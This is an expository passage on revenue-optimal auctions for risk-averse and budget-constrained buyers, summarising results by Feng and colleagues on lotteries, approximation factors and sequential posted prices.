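The auction takes a familiar form in two cases with identical buyers and a concave R. A risk-averse buyer facing a per-unit price buys either the whole good or nothing. A chance z of winning would give an average surplus of z(v − p), which is no more than the better of these two choices gives, and would add risk. Risk-averse buyers therefore have the same demand curves as risk-neutral ones, so the auction is a second-price auction with Myerson's reserve price, and the allocation is monotone in value.

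If buyers have private budgets, the seller draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 for each buyer and enters a bid equal to the smaller of v and w/U, where v is the buyer's value and w is the buyer's budget. The highest bid wins if it meets the reserve price. Each buyer faces a price equal to the larger of the reserve and the highest rival bid. Buyers who value the good at less than this price pay nothing. The others pay the smaller of the price and their whole budget, even if they lose.

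Selling chances of winning can earn much more than an ordinary reserve price. Suppose a single buyer has a value of 1 and a budget that is at least z with probability 0.01/z, for z from 0.01 to 1. If the buyer pays only on winning, no price earns more than 0.01 in expectation. A price of 1 per unit of winning probability earns about 0.056, because the buyer spends their whole budget.

Feng and colleagues prove that if the seller knows only the expected demand curves, no other mechanism guarantees more revenue than this auction. For given demand curves, the auction earns the same whatever the buyers' utility functions are. It is optimal if the buyers are risk neutral, which the seller cannot rule out.

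### How much could a better-informed seller gain?

A seller who knows the buyers' utility functions and the distribution of types may be able to earn more with a tailored menu of lotteries. Feng and colleagues measure the possible gain from one buyer by comparing the best mechanism with the best per-unit price, which may be random, under each limit on the average probability of sale. They call the buyer ζ-resemblant, meaning close to a risk-neutral buyer by a factor of ζ, if the best mechanism never earns more than ζ times what the best per-unit price earns.

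| Buyer | Assumption about values | ζ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, any attitude to risk | f/(1 − F) never falls | e, about 2.72 |
| Known budget | regular | 1 |
| Private budget, independent of value | regular | 3 |
| Private budget, correlated with value | regular | no limit |

With several buyers, these factors multiply the loss that the same auction can suffer with risk-neutral buyers. That risk-neutral loss is measured against a benchmark that limits the number of sales only on average. It is at most a factor of 1.66 with one good for sale and approaches 1 as the number of goods grows. The comparison covers every incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation, including non-monotone ones and those in which losers pay, so it is more demanding than the one Fu and colleagues use.

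The result for risk-averse buyers has a short proof. Such a buyer never pays more on average than the good is worth to them, so revenue cannot exceed the average value the mechanism delivers. When f/(1 − F) never falls, a posted price earns at least 1/e of that value. The proof does not use the incentive constraints, so the true gap can be far smaller. For the buyer with constant absolute risk aversion of degree 5 and a uniform value, the optimal menu earned only 11 per cent more than a posted price.

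When budgets and values are correlated, the seller can use budgets to tell apart buyers with different values. Suppose values lie between 1 and k, with density proportional to 1/v², and a buyer with value v has a budget of 2k − v. No per-unit price earns more than 2. But the seller can charge each type slightly less than its value most of the time, and its entire budget with tiny probability. Buyers with higher values have smaller budgets, so they cannot afford the offers meant for lower values. Revenue is then close to the buyer's value and grows with ln k. Feng and colleagues consider such extreme price discrimination impractical, but it shows that a seller who knows only the demand curves may miss most of the possible revenue.

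Typical losses may be much smaller than the bounds suggest. Feng and colleagues calculate the revenue when a seller with 20 goods approaches 200 buyers one at a time with a per-unit price until the goods run out. An upper bound on the optimal revenue exceeds this revenue by less than 15.3 per cent for buyers with constant absolute risk aversion and uniform values, and by less than 9.5 per cent for buyers whose values and budgets are independent and uniform.

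Selling through sequential offers also works for buyers who do not maximise expected utility. In the auction, the price depends on the rivals' reports, and before learning it such buyers may want to commit to a demand different from the one they would choose afterwards. Feng, Hartline and Li, in *Simple Mechanisms for Agents with Non-linear Utilities*, an earlier draft of the same work, point out that sequential offers avoid this problem because each buyer knows the price before choosing. The approximation guarantees then carry over, even for goods whose demand rises with the price.
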